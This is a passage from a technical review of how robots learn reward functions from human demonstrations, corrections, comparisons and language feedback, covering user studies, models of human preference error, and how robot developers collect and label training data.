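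Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* creates comparisons without asking the user for a ranking. The robot generates variations of each motion the user demonstrates and learns to give the original a higher reward than the variations. This works if most changes make the motion worse. If the user's hand wobbled and some variations are smoother, the robot will treat the wobble as something she wanted.

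### Correcting the robot's motion

A user can also improve a motion that the robot proposes. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2015), Jain, Sharma and colleagues have the robot learn from slight improvements, so the user never has to produce an ideal motion. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues study corrections that the user makes by pushing or pulling the arm as it moves.

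When a user corrects a robot's motion, the robot can infer that she prefers the changed motion to the original. A correction is like a comparison in which the user supplies one of the options. If the arm passes a box with an average clearance of 5 cm and she pushes the arm out to 12 cm without changing where it lands, the robot can infer that she values clearance. With an ordinary comparison, she would have to wait for the robot to show her a wider path.

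Mehta and Losey tested a combination of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons with 15 people and a seven-joint robot arm. Five people taught the arm to carry a cup close to a table, five to keep its distance from a person, and five to scoop with a cup and pour. Everyone used four learning methods and gave feedback six times with each.

| Method | Feedback from each person |
|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations directly | 6 demonstrations |
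| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6 demonstrations |
| A method first developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons |
| Mehta and Losey's method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons |

The robot's final motion generally came closer to the ideal one with the combined method, but the advantage over all three alternatives was significant only for keeping a distance from the person. Participants thought the combined method learned best, but they found giving feedback about equally easy with all four methods. They were no more willing to use the combined method in future than the one that copied demonstrations directly.

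This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback type, because each group of people used four different learning algorithms. The method that mixed demonstrations with comparisons also did poorly, which Mehta and Losey attribute to too little data. Six pieces of feedback may not be enough for it. In simulation, they kept their own algorithm and varied only the feedback. Using all three types worked best, and corrections alone beat either demonstrations or comparisons alone.

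The researchers think corrections did well because the robot updated its behaviour after each one. The simulated user gave all its demonstrations before the robot learned anything, so it could not focus on the robot's remaining mistakes. Part of the benefit of corrections may therefore come from their timing. Demonstrations might improve too if the user could watch the robot's latest attempt before giving another.

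Both methods that relied on demonstrations also let people correct part of the robot's motion. Real participants sometimes chose to demonstrate the whole task again instead, because after two demonstrations the robot's behaviour was still far from what they wanted. Akgun and colleagues similarly found that students did best at editing when the motion was already nearly right. A user may need to demonstrate a motion first and correct it later.

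The robot can also misinterpret a correction if it lacks the right features. Mehta and Losey had simulated users teach a real arm tasks such as carrying a cup upright. They compared their method with one that, like that of Jain and colleagues, builds its reward function from a fixed list of features. With a complete list, the fixed-feature method did at least as well as theirs. But when the list contained only the distance to the goal, the robot treated every correction as evidence about that distance, even when the user was correcting the cup's angle. Comparisons would have the same problem, since the robot can interpret an answer only by using the features it has.

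### Telling the robot what to change

A comparison shows which motion the user likes better but not why. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the user explain by typing a sentence such as "move farther from the stove" after watching one motion.

The robot first learns to represent motions and sentences as lists of numbers in the same space. It trains on pairs of motions, each with a sentence describing how they differ, so that the list for "move faster" gives the direction from a slower motion towards a faster one. When a user watches a motion and types a sentence, the robot adds the sentence's numbers to the motion's. The result represents an imagined motion, and the robot learns to give it a higher reward than the original.

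The robot also learns from what the person did not say. If she mentions the stove, it infers that moving away from the stove would help more than another change she could have mentioned, such as moving faster. In simulation, using both inferences worked better than using either alone.

The sentence gives little information about how large a change she wants. Training pushes every sentence's vector towards the same length in this space, so "slightly slower" and "much slower" would move the imagined motion about equally far. She may need several more sentences to settle on a speed.

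Hirota and colleagues tested the method with 10 people who taught a six-joint arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 answers in sentences and 20 by comparing two motions. Half started with sentences and half with comparisons. They all rated the robot's best motion after every five answers and filled in a survey at the end.

| | Sentences | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Called the method time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
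| Called it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Called it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Average survey scores were 23.9% higher for sentences than for comparisons, and people rated the resulting motions higher over the session as a whole (p < .05). Giving a sentence also took 11.3% less time than making a comparison, including typing. A user had to watch only one motion before typing, but a comparison required her to watch two and choose between them, even if they were nearly the same.

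The comparisons in this test were at a disadvantage because the robot chose its queries at random instead of actively selecting informative ones. When Hirota and colleagues added active querying for sentences in another experiment with 10 people, survey scores rose by 8.31%, but ratings of the robot's motions did not improve significantly. The robot had only 32 motions to choose from, so random and active queries often overlapped. Everyone in the main test had already used sentences in an earlier experiment, which may have made that method feel more familiar.

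The method also needs preparation. Before the test, the researchers collected 321 motions and 496 sentences about speed, the pan and the spoon. The robot might not be able to interpret a request to avoid some other object. People can compare two motions without this vocabulary, although the robot still needs some way to represent the difference.

### Effort and time

Advocates of comparisons often assume that choosing between two motions is easier than demonstrating one. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested this with 72 people who played an online game of landing a spacecraft, with four keys for control. Each person gave five answers of each of these kinds:

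- landing the spacecraft themselves
- giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a video of a landing
- choosing the better of two videos
- marking the best part of one video

Participants took longer to compare two videos than to demonstrate a landing, and felt less confident in their answers. They ranked demonstrating as their favourite method, followed by comparing, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and marking the best part, which they also found hardest. Koppol and colleagues put corrections in the same broad category as marking but did not test corrections, so the difficulty of marking doesn't show that people find it hard to push a robot's arm into a better position.

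People's ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between demonstrating and comparing. Participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, as another measure of effort. They reacted more slowly while demonstrating than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, perhaps because their hands were already busy.

A four-key game is much easier to control than a seven-joint arm, and playing it may be more fun than watching it. Koppol and colleagues also judged performance by time and confidence, and did not test how well a robot could learn from the answers. Players in Reddy and colleagues' study often crashed in a similar game, so people may enjoy demonstrating a landing even when they do it badly.

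Preferences also depended on the task. In a photo-captioning task, where demonstrating meant typing a caption, another 72 people liked giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down best, comparing two captions second, and typing their own third.

None of these experiments gave people equal time with each kind of feedback. Palan and colleagues matched their two systems by how well a simulated user could teach with them, while the other researchers matched the number of answers. The choice of what to match can change which method looks more efficient.

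Suppose a demonstration takes one minute and a user needs 10 seconds to answer a query. Five demonstrations take five minutes. One demonstration and 15 queries take almost 15 minutes if the robot needs 45 seconds to prepare each query, but only three and a half minutes if the queries are ready in advance. The follow-up to DemPref did some of this preparation in advance by calculating the features of 500,000 queries to choose from. If the robot prepares each query while the user waits, a fair test would let the demonstrator use the extra 10 minutes to practise or to replace her worst attempts.

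## Experiments on the mistakes people make when comparing robot motions

Comparisons teach a robot what a user wants only if she usually picks the motion she prefers. Researchers can't look up which motion that is, so they have to find errors indirectly, for example by repeating a question to see whether her answer changes.

### When the best question is the hardest

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot learning how fast a user wants it to reach for a plate. Her ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 m/s. If she never made mistakes, the robot would learn most by splitting this range in half, so it might ask her to compare motions at 4.9 m/s and 5.1 m/s, which she could hardly tell apart.

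Motions at 2 and 8 m/s split the range at 5 m/s, just as motions at 4.9 and 5.1 m/s do, but they are much easier to compare. Suppose the user's ideal speed is 8 m/s, she loses 1 point for each m/s above or below it, and her rationality coefficient β is 1. She would pick 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, but 8 over 2 99.8% of the time. Averaged over all the ideal speeds she might have, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 yields about 0.007 bits of information, and comparing 2 with 8 yields about 0.76.

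A robot asks questions like the first when its rule for choosing queries doesn't account for human error. Volume removal, the rule DemPref used, has this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues explain that it still works fairly well in practice because the search for a query usually stops at another one before it reaches a pair of identical motions.

The paper also reports the user study described in the previous section, in which people found queries easier when the robot chose them for information gain. After each query, participants said whether they could tell the two motions apart. Volume removal produced several pairs they could not distinguish, a problem which choosing queries for information gain avoided. The difference was significant in the driving and tossing simulations.

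People can find a question easy and still answer it wrongly. The researchers didn't know what their participants wanted, so they could count errors only for simulated users. These users made fewer errors when questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal, especially in the first few questions, but only slightly fewer than when questions were chosen at random. This suggests that the gap between the two methods arises more because volume removal picks unusually hard questions than because information gain picks unusually easy ones.

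A pair can also be hard to judge because the motions differ in several ways at once. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested a rule, again only in simulation, that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others. If this rule were taken so far that every pair differed only in clearance or only in accuracy, the user's answers would not show how much accuracy she would give up for more clearance.

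### Letting people say "about equal"

Another remedy is to let the user say that two motions are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a number δ to the noisily rational model for the smallest difference she can perceive. With β at 1, the chance that she picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B))))

The formula for the chance that she picks B is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance that she answers "about equal". The table applies these formulas to the earlier trajectories A, B and C, whose rewards are 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, with δ = 1.

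| Pair | Picks the worse one if she has to choose | Picks the better one | Says "about equal" | Picks the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 27% | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| A and C | 5% | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The last three columns show her answers when "about equal" is available. For A and B, the option more than halves her wrong answers, but it also replaces many of her right ones. The robot can still learn from an "about equal" answer that the two rewards are probably close.

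In simulation, offering an "about equal" option consistently reduced errors. Bıyık and colleagues did not offer it in their user study, so we don't know how often those participants would have used it. A tired user might choose it to avoid a difficult trade-off, and the robot would wrongly treat her answer as indifference.

### Asking the same question twice

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people gave the same answer to a repeated question. In the main study, 42 people watched videos of a simulated arm moving a can from one table to another. Each person compared 105 different pairs of motions and saw ten of those pairs again at intervals during the session.

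Half the participants used an ordinary interface with two videos side by side. The others used FARPLS, which charts the feature in which each motion is most unusual and lets people jump to key moments such as collisions. FARPLS begins with pairs of very different motions so that people see the range of behaviour early.

| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated question | 79% | 89% |
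| Total time | 22 min 30 s | 31 min 17 s |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in answers (1–7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Boredom (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. People with the ordinary interface were less consistent but about as confident, which Lyu and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence.

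A person who chose between two motions at random would repeat her answer half the time, so 79% is only 29 percentage points above chance. If we assume that all pairs were equally hard, that people had only two possible answers, and that errors were independent, then people picked the motion they liked less in roughly 12% of answers with the ordinary interface and 6% with FARPLS. The noisily rational model with β at 1 predicts a 12% error rate when the two motions differ in reward by about 2.

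On the same assumptions, each answer gave about 0.47 bits of information with the ordinary interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, a gain of 43%. But people took 39% longer with FARPLS, so a robot would learn about as much per minute from either group. FARPLS would therefore be more useful when there are few pairs of motions to compare than when the user has little time.

Part of the gain in consistency may come from the messages FARPLS showed people, rather than from seeing the motions better. It showed praise when they repeated an earlier answer and suggested a break when they didn't, which may have encouraged them to remember their answers. The ordinary interface showed no such messages.

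People's answers can also be consistent but wrong. FARPLS highlights a feature because it is unusual, whether or not the user cares about it. Someone who always picked the motion with the better-looking chart would score 100% for consistency, but the robot would learn little about what she wanted. Lyu and colleagues had too little data to train a reward function, so they could not test whether a robot learns better from the more consistent answers.

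### What people miss in a video

Lyu and colleagues also asked the 21 people who had used the ordinary interface which features of the motions they had overlooked.

| Feature | People who overlooked it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Power used | 18 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Angle between gripper and can | 8 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Time taken | 6 |
| Smoothness of the path | 2 |
| Collisions | 0 |

Most people ignored power and force, unsurprisingly, since neither is visible on video. But six people also overlooked the time taken, even though they saw the motions side by side. Showing two motions together makes a difference easier to see, but people can still miss it if they aren't looking for it.

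A robot may wrongly infer that a user doesn't care about a feature she can't see. Suppose a motion is worth 0.1 points less to her for each newton of force the gripper applies to a carton. The robot shows her videos of two motions that look the same, but the gripper squeezes with 5 newtons in one and 40 in the other. If she could feel the difference, she would pick the gentler motion 97% of the time, but from the videos she can only guess.

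After ten such queries, she may have picked each kind of motion five times. A robot that sets β to 1 would calculate that these answers are about 50,000 times as likely if she doesn't care about force than if she cares as much as she really does. Asking more questions would make the robot more confident in its mistaken belief that she doesn't care about force.

The robot could show force on screen or not try to learn about force from videos. FARPLS charts force when it is the most unusual feature of a motion, and its users said they had noticed all of the system's features. Some participants wanted it to always display the invisible features. Others wanted clearer explanations, since a reading of 40 newtons means little to someone who doesn't know how much force would crush a carton.

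### Boredom, hesitation and disagreement

Before building FARPLS, Lyu and colleagues watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of motions with a basic interface. Sessions averaged only 15 minutes, but one participant called the task "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left.

In the main study, people answered faster as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as growing familiarity with the task, but people also speed up when they lose interest. The researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether answers to repeated questions become less consistent towards the end, but they would have to pool results from many people because each person had only ten repeats.

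These changes in speed matter if a robot uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is. In Xing's experiment with tilted bars, people took longer when the two options were closer. With robot motions, response time also depends on practice, video length and how much information is on the screen.

Suppose a user takes 20 seconds per answer at the start of a session and 10 seconds at the end, although her preferences are equally strong throughout. A robot that treats slow answers as signs of weak preferences will give her early answers too little weight. It could correct for this by comparing each response time with her recent average. A bored user who clicks without watching is a worse problem, because the robot would treat her quick answers as signs of strong preferences.

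Two people can also disagree without either making a mistake. All 12 participants in the first study prioritized either safety or efficiency. These two groups may give opposite answers every time they compare a fast motion that passes close to the table edge with a slow one that stays well away from it. A robot that learns one reward function from everyone would treat their disagreement as noise.

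Asking people the same question more than once helps separate disagreement from error. If everyone wants the same thing and makes independent errors at the same rate, two people should agree with each other as often as one person agrees with herself. If people repeat their own answers 79% of the time but match each other's only 65% of the time, they probably want different things. The robot should then learn a separate reward function for each person or group.

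Lyu and colleagues score each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for no preference, and measure disagreement by the variance of the scores. If half the people pick each motion, the variance is 0.25, but if nobody has a preference, it is 0. The average score is 0.5 in both cases, so a robot that used only the average could not distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one.

### Changing one's mind after seeing the consequences

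People may also change their standards as they learn what the robot can do. One participant in the first study by Lyu and colleagues at first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, because he expected that it couldn't pick up a fallen can. He cared less about this after seeing it do so. His earlier answers were sensible given what he knew then, but they no longer matched what he wanted.

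Comparisons can also lead people to revise instructions they have given a robot. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people drew traffic rules for a delivery robot on a map of a factory. The rules included one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, and each person drew between 10 and 38 of them. They then chose up to 20 times between the robot's current path and an alternative that might break some of their rules. The screen showed how long each path took and which rules it broke.

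Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, and on average they chose the alternative 44% of the time. The robot's trips took 81% longer with the original rules than with no rules, and 55% longer after participants made their choices. The participants whose rules had slowed the robot most saved the most time.

These results suggest that people find it hard to foresee what their rules will do, and that comparisons help them find out. But people don't necessarily prefer a faster robot. The screen showed travel times, which may have led participants to give speed more weight than usual. They rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour at between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 at every stage, so they didn't feel that the choices had improved it much.

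Four of the 31 people gave answers that no fixed set of weights could explain. They may have chosen the wrong answer by accident, changed their minds, had circular preferences, or cared about a rule more in some places than in others. More than four people probably made mistakes, because many mistakes don't contradict the person's other answers.

Some participants were frustrated at having to choose between two bad paths. Others rejected a path that broke one minor rule and one major one, although they would have accepted breaking the minor rule alone. The robot couldn't determine from this choice which rule they objected to. Almost half of the participants wanted to edit their rules during the comparisons, which would have let them give the robot this information directly.

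### Judging rewards or judging decisions

So far, we have assumed that people prefer the motion with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions this assumption for short clips, which show only part of a task.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before it reaches a goal. Two clips each show it taking two steps from a square five steps from the goal. In one clip it moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. It loses 2 points in both, so someone who compared only the points lost would have no preference. Most people would surely prefer the first clip.

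Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the robot's decisions fall short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

Here V is the highest total reward the robot can still earn from a given position.

| Clip | V(start) | Reward collected | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
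| Towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

If people make noisily rational choices based on regret instead of reward, they will pick the first clip 98% of the time. The reward and regret models agree when both motions start in the same place, run to the end of the task and have predictable results. The difference therefore matters most when clips are short, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, which used clips of only a second or two.

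The models also differ when a motion's result depends partly on luck. In the earlier example, the risky direct path was worth 2 points when it missed the box but only 0.9 on average, while the safe detour was worth 1.5. A user who judges results will prefer a direct motion that missed the box to the detour, while a user who judges decisions will prefer the detour because it is worth more on average.

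### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested the models on a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually loses 1 or 2 for each move. After learning the rules, 50 people gave 1,812 preferences between short clips.

The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, the reward model 54% and guessing 50%. Even the regret model leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained.

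Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward collected, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, as the regret model predicts. When the researchers trained the van on small sets of answers, it learned to drive nearly optimally more often with the regret model. With large sets, both models worked well.

A weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people can recognise good decisions, much as inverse reinforcement learning assumes they can demonstrate them. Good decisions are harder to recognise with a seven-joint arm than on a small grid, because a user may not know that a strange swing of the elbow is the best way round a box.

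### What goes wrong with the wrong model

If a robot learns only from differences in total reward between clips, it can't learn whether each step should subtract a point or add one. Suppose it changes the reward for every step in the example from −1 to +1. Both two-step clips gain 4 points, so the difference between them is still zero and the predicted answers stay the same. But the robot now earns a point for every step, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments. The problem doesn't arise if every attempt lasts the same number of steps, which may be one reason researchers often fix the length.

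*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a related mistake, in which people judge decisions but the robot assumes they are judging rewards. In the example, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. The robot would therefore learn rewards of 0 and −2, although the true reward for each step is −1.

With those rewards, the robot would still head for the goal. But rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 fit the same comparisons equally well, and with them the robot could step forwards and back forever, earning a point each time. The learned rewards also depend on where the goal was during training. If someone moved the goal to the other side of the robot, the learned rewards would send it the wrong way, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would still lead it to the goal.

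### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the robot's model. In the delivery game, some participants saw each clip's reward or regret on screen, some learned to calculate it, and some answered a reworded question.

| Method | Answers moved towards the reward model | Answers moved towards the regret model |
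|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then answering about a new game | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | Slightly | Not significantly |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each condition, but the others had only 9 or 10. Showing people numbers calculated from the reward function is not a practical remedy, because a robot that could calculate them would already know that function.

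Training is more practical, but it can tire people. Participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating when they moved to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this is why the training had no effect there. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's preferences already fitted the regret model better than trained people's preferences fitted the reward model.

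The robot didn't always learn better when people's answers fitted a model more closely. After people learned to judge reward in the original game, their answers fitted the reward model better, but the van drove worse after learning from them. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what reward comparisons can reveal.

Changing the question is the easiest method. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards judging reward. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the reward collected and where the van ended up. This wording significantly moved people towards judging decisions instead, so designers need to test a question's wording before relying on it.

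People may also answer differently because they know a machine will learn from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system a norm. A user might pick the slower of two motions because she thinks robots should be careful, even though she would prefer the faster one in her own kitchen.

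## What robot developers collect from people in practice

Developers of large robot-learning systems still rely on demonstrations, even though people demonstrate badly. *Single-Controller Teleoperation and Multimodal Dataset Generation for a Mobile Manipulator* (2026) calls teleoperation the primary way to produce large robot datasets, but says that demonstrations are slow and costly to collect and that their quality depends on the controls. Developers mostly use comparisons later, to refine or rank robots that have already learned from demonstrations, and a computer program often makes them.

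### How much people demonstrate

A generalist robot model is a neural network that can perform many tasks, often on several kinds of robot. Many take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands, so researchers call them vision-language-action models.

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) presents an open dataset of over 3,500 hours and compares it with earlier ones. The table also includes two datasets used to train the model in *UniWAM* (2026), with the number of hours its developers used. The last row comes from *π*0.6* (2025), by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

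| Dataset | Hours | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | about 100 | One low-cost arm |
| DROID | about 365 | One seven-joint arm |
| MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM | 720 | Two arms, 28 tasks |
| RoboCOIN | about 1,088 | Various two-armed robots |
| AgiBot World | about 3,000 | Two-armed robot costing $30,000, about 200 tasks |
| The new open dataset | over 3,500 | Two-armed station costing $8,000, 195 tasks |
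| Physical Intelligence's training data | tens of thousands | Many kinds |

One person working 40 hours a week would need almost 90 weeks to record 3,500 hours.

Developers still rely on demonstrations, but they also look for ones that don't require anyone to steer a robot. About half of the 10,000 hours of data behind UniWAM shows human hands at work. Another 1,600 hours are simulated data from InternData-A1, and the remaining third or so comes from real robots. GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, combines 88 hours of real teleoperation with 780,000 synthetic trajectories. In *CAPEX* (2026), a general-purpose AI model controls the robot, and its successful attempts become training data for a smaller model.

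### Why demonstrations come first

A robot that moves its joints at random will almost never fold a shirt, so it would learn little about folding from a user comparing two of its attempts. A demonstration shows the robot which movements to make, and its attempts then become good enough to compare. The main preference-based methods in this section, including DemPref, all start with a robot that has learned from demonstrations.

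Demonstrations also contain far more detail than comparisons. For *RoboDojo* (2026), operators recorded 1,800 demonstrations of 18 tasks on three types of robot, for a total of 17.91 hours. The average demonstration lasts 36 seconds and contains about 895 frames, each with camera images and the robot's state. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so much of this data is redundant. But watching two motions of that length would take 72 seconds, and choosing between them would give the robot at most one bit of information.

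Different developers can reuse the same recordings. UniWAM's developers used nearly 1,500 hours from two versions of AgiBot World. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports using 2,400 hours from another version, along with smaller collections, including 29 hours recorded on the ALOHA leader-follower system.

Large projects can avoid some of the difficulties participants had in the interface experiments. RoboDojo's operators used leader arms of the same type as the arms they controlled, an interface that the two main device comparisons did not include. Practice matters too. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's newer model folded a T-shirt on a robot that had never been trained to fold laundry, and did as well as expert operators on their first attempts with that robot. The experts might well have improved with more attempts.

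### What developers do about poor demonstrations

The simplest remedy is to check the recordings. RoboDojo's developers inspected every trajectory by hand. They collected 100 demonstrations of each task, using four operators so that the robot would not learn one person's habits. *AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people steer simulated robots in a web browser and has collected more than 50,000 trajectories across 207 tasks. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, filters out poor ones and smooths the rest.

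Smoothing removes wobbles caused by the controls, but it could also remove motion the operator intended. If she pauses the robot before it passes a person's hand, smoothing may remove the pause as if it were hesitation. Filtering by success keeps clumsy motions that happen to finish the task.

Physical Intelligence keeps poor demonstrations and labels them. Ai and colleagues trained their model on good and bad demonstrations, failures, and attempts by earlier models. Each attempt can carry three labels:

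- its length, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps
- a quality score from 1 to 5
- a mark on any segment that contains a mistake, such as a failed grasp

People supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes. During training, the model receives these labels along with the instruction, so it learns how a fast, careful attempt differs from a slow, careless one. When the robot performs a task, its operator can ask for high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues argue that without the labels, the model would average the different ways of doing the task and perform worse.

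The quality score is an absolute rating, with about as many levels as people can identify for many simple qualities. The model learns from many attempts, so random errors in individual scores should partly cancel out. But more data would not correct a gradual drift in the raters' standards.

Another remedy is to let an operator take over when the robot makes a mistake. For *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026), operators recorded 200 ordinary demonstrations to train a robot, then recorded 50 more trajectories in which they corrected it as it worked. These corrections show the robot how to recover from situations that competent demonstrators rarely get into.

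Amin and colleagues also use corrections, but warn that taking over from the robot disrupts the task and that even experts do not correct it consistently. They say corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. Their training method still treats every correction as a good action, so it relies on experts to fix large mistakes and on another kind of feedback for finer improvements.

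### Learning from success and failure

That other feedback is a label for whether each attempt succeeded. In RECAP, the method Amin and colleagues use, the robot loses 1 point for every time step and a large number of points if it fails. A second neural network, the value function, uses observations of the task to predict the points still to come. For an attempt that will succeed, the correct prediction is minus the number of steps remaining.

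RECAP uses these predictions to judge individual actions:

advantage = reward collected + V(later) − V(now)

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 600 more steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 500. The robot has lost 50 points but is 100 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +50. If it had dropped a sleeve and the prediction had risen to 640, the advantage would be −90.

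This is the regret formula with its sign reversed, except that V predicts the result if the robot continued as in its training data, whereas regret uses the best possible result. RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. The robot trains on both kinds of action, then aims for positive ones when performing the task.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On espresso and varied laundry, adding data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour and roughly halved its failures. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the researchers used no corrections. They collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and the robot's hourly output rose by 50%.

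In another test, a shirt counted as correctly folded only if its collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. During these rounds, people applied this stricter definition of success but did not demonstrate the task again or correct the robot.

A success label conveys at most one bit of information, as a comparison does, but a person has to watch only one attempt to give it. If a robot has up to ten minutes to assemble a box, comparing two attempts at normal speed could take 20 minutes. Developers can also measure speed with a clock instead of asking people to judge it. However, Amin and colleagues didn't test RECAP against any method that learned from human comparisons, so their results don't show that success labels work better than comparisons.

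Success labels give little guidance when the robot rarely succeeds. Developers can instead score its progress through the task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robometer* that progress is easy to score in a good demonstration. If an expert takes 40 seconds to put a cup on a shelf, the frame at 10 seconds gets a score of 0.25 and the last frame gets 1. But if a robot lifts the cup, drops it and starts again, its progress goes up and down, and someone would have to decide how much to subtract for the drop.

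Liang and colleagues therefore train a reward model on progress scores for good attempts and comparisons for the rest. A program creates the comparisons in three ways:

- It prefers a successful attempt to a failed one at the same task, or the one that made more progress.
- It prefers an attempt at the requested task to an attempt at another task.
- It plays part of a demonstration backwards, as though the robot were undoing its work, and prefers the original.

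The dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, as well as recordings of people. The model's rewards ranked attempts 14% better on average than those of the best earlier methods, as measured by rank correlation. The model was also 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poor ones.

Liang and colleagues cite psychologists' findings that people often judge by comparing, but their system did not require people to make any comparisons. They use comparisons because a failed attempt has no obvious score, which would be a problem even if people scored perfectly consistently. They also keep the progress scores, which indicate how large the robot's rewards should be.

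### Comparisons made from scores

Developers can also use comparisons to adjust a trained robot model directly, without first learning a reward function. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, adapted a technique called direct preference optimization, which others had developed for language models. Its training data consist of pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred trajectory more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model:

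P(preferred beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])))

Here π(preferred) is the probability that the adjusted model produces the preferred trajectory, and π₀(preferred) is the same probability for the original model. The parameter β controls how close the adjusted model stays to the original. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred trajectory and halved that of the rejected one, the formula gives 80%.

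GRAPE doesn't ask people which attempts they prefer, because Zhang and colleagues consider human annotation too costly. It gives each attempt a single score based on whether it succeeded, how likely the robot's model was to produce it, and how well it met goals such as avoiding collisions. To measure how well an attempt met these goals, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, splits the task into stages, and a language model writes a formula for each stage that penalises attempts for falling short. GRAPE then pairs each of the highest-scoring attempts with each of the lowest-scoring ones, so five of each would give 25 pairs.

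Zhang and colleagues tested GRAPE on real robots in 30 tasks.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| GRAPE | 50.3% |
| Preference tuning on individual steps | 39.3% |
| Imitating demonstrations, same base model | 32.3% |
| Imitating demonstrations, an older model (Octo) | 5.7% |

The preference pairs helped, but they contain no information beyond what was in the scores. GRAPE also learned from its own failures, which the imitation methods did not use. The results therefore do not show that comparisons are better than scores, and they do not measure how reliably people give either.

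Later methods use a similar procedure. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), a robot model proposes several pairings of a written description with a motion, and a scoring model marks the best as preferred and the worst as rejected. *PrefPI* (2026) reports that preference-guided training can take a robot well beyond its original behaviour. Its robot could barely throw an object at first but threw it much farther after 14 rounds.

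*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of self-driving research, repeats the claim that comparisons are easier to obtain. It also warns that comparisons may bring little improvement if the two trajectories don't differ in ways that matter, such as comfort or safety. Pairing the best attempts with the worst makes the preferred one obvious, but it may not teach the robot how to choose between two good attempts.

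### Asking people about one quality at a time

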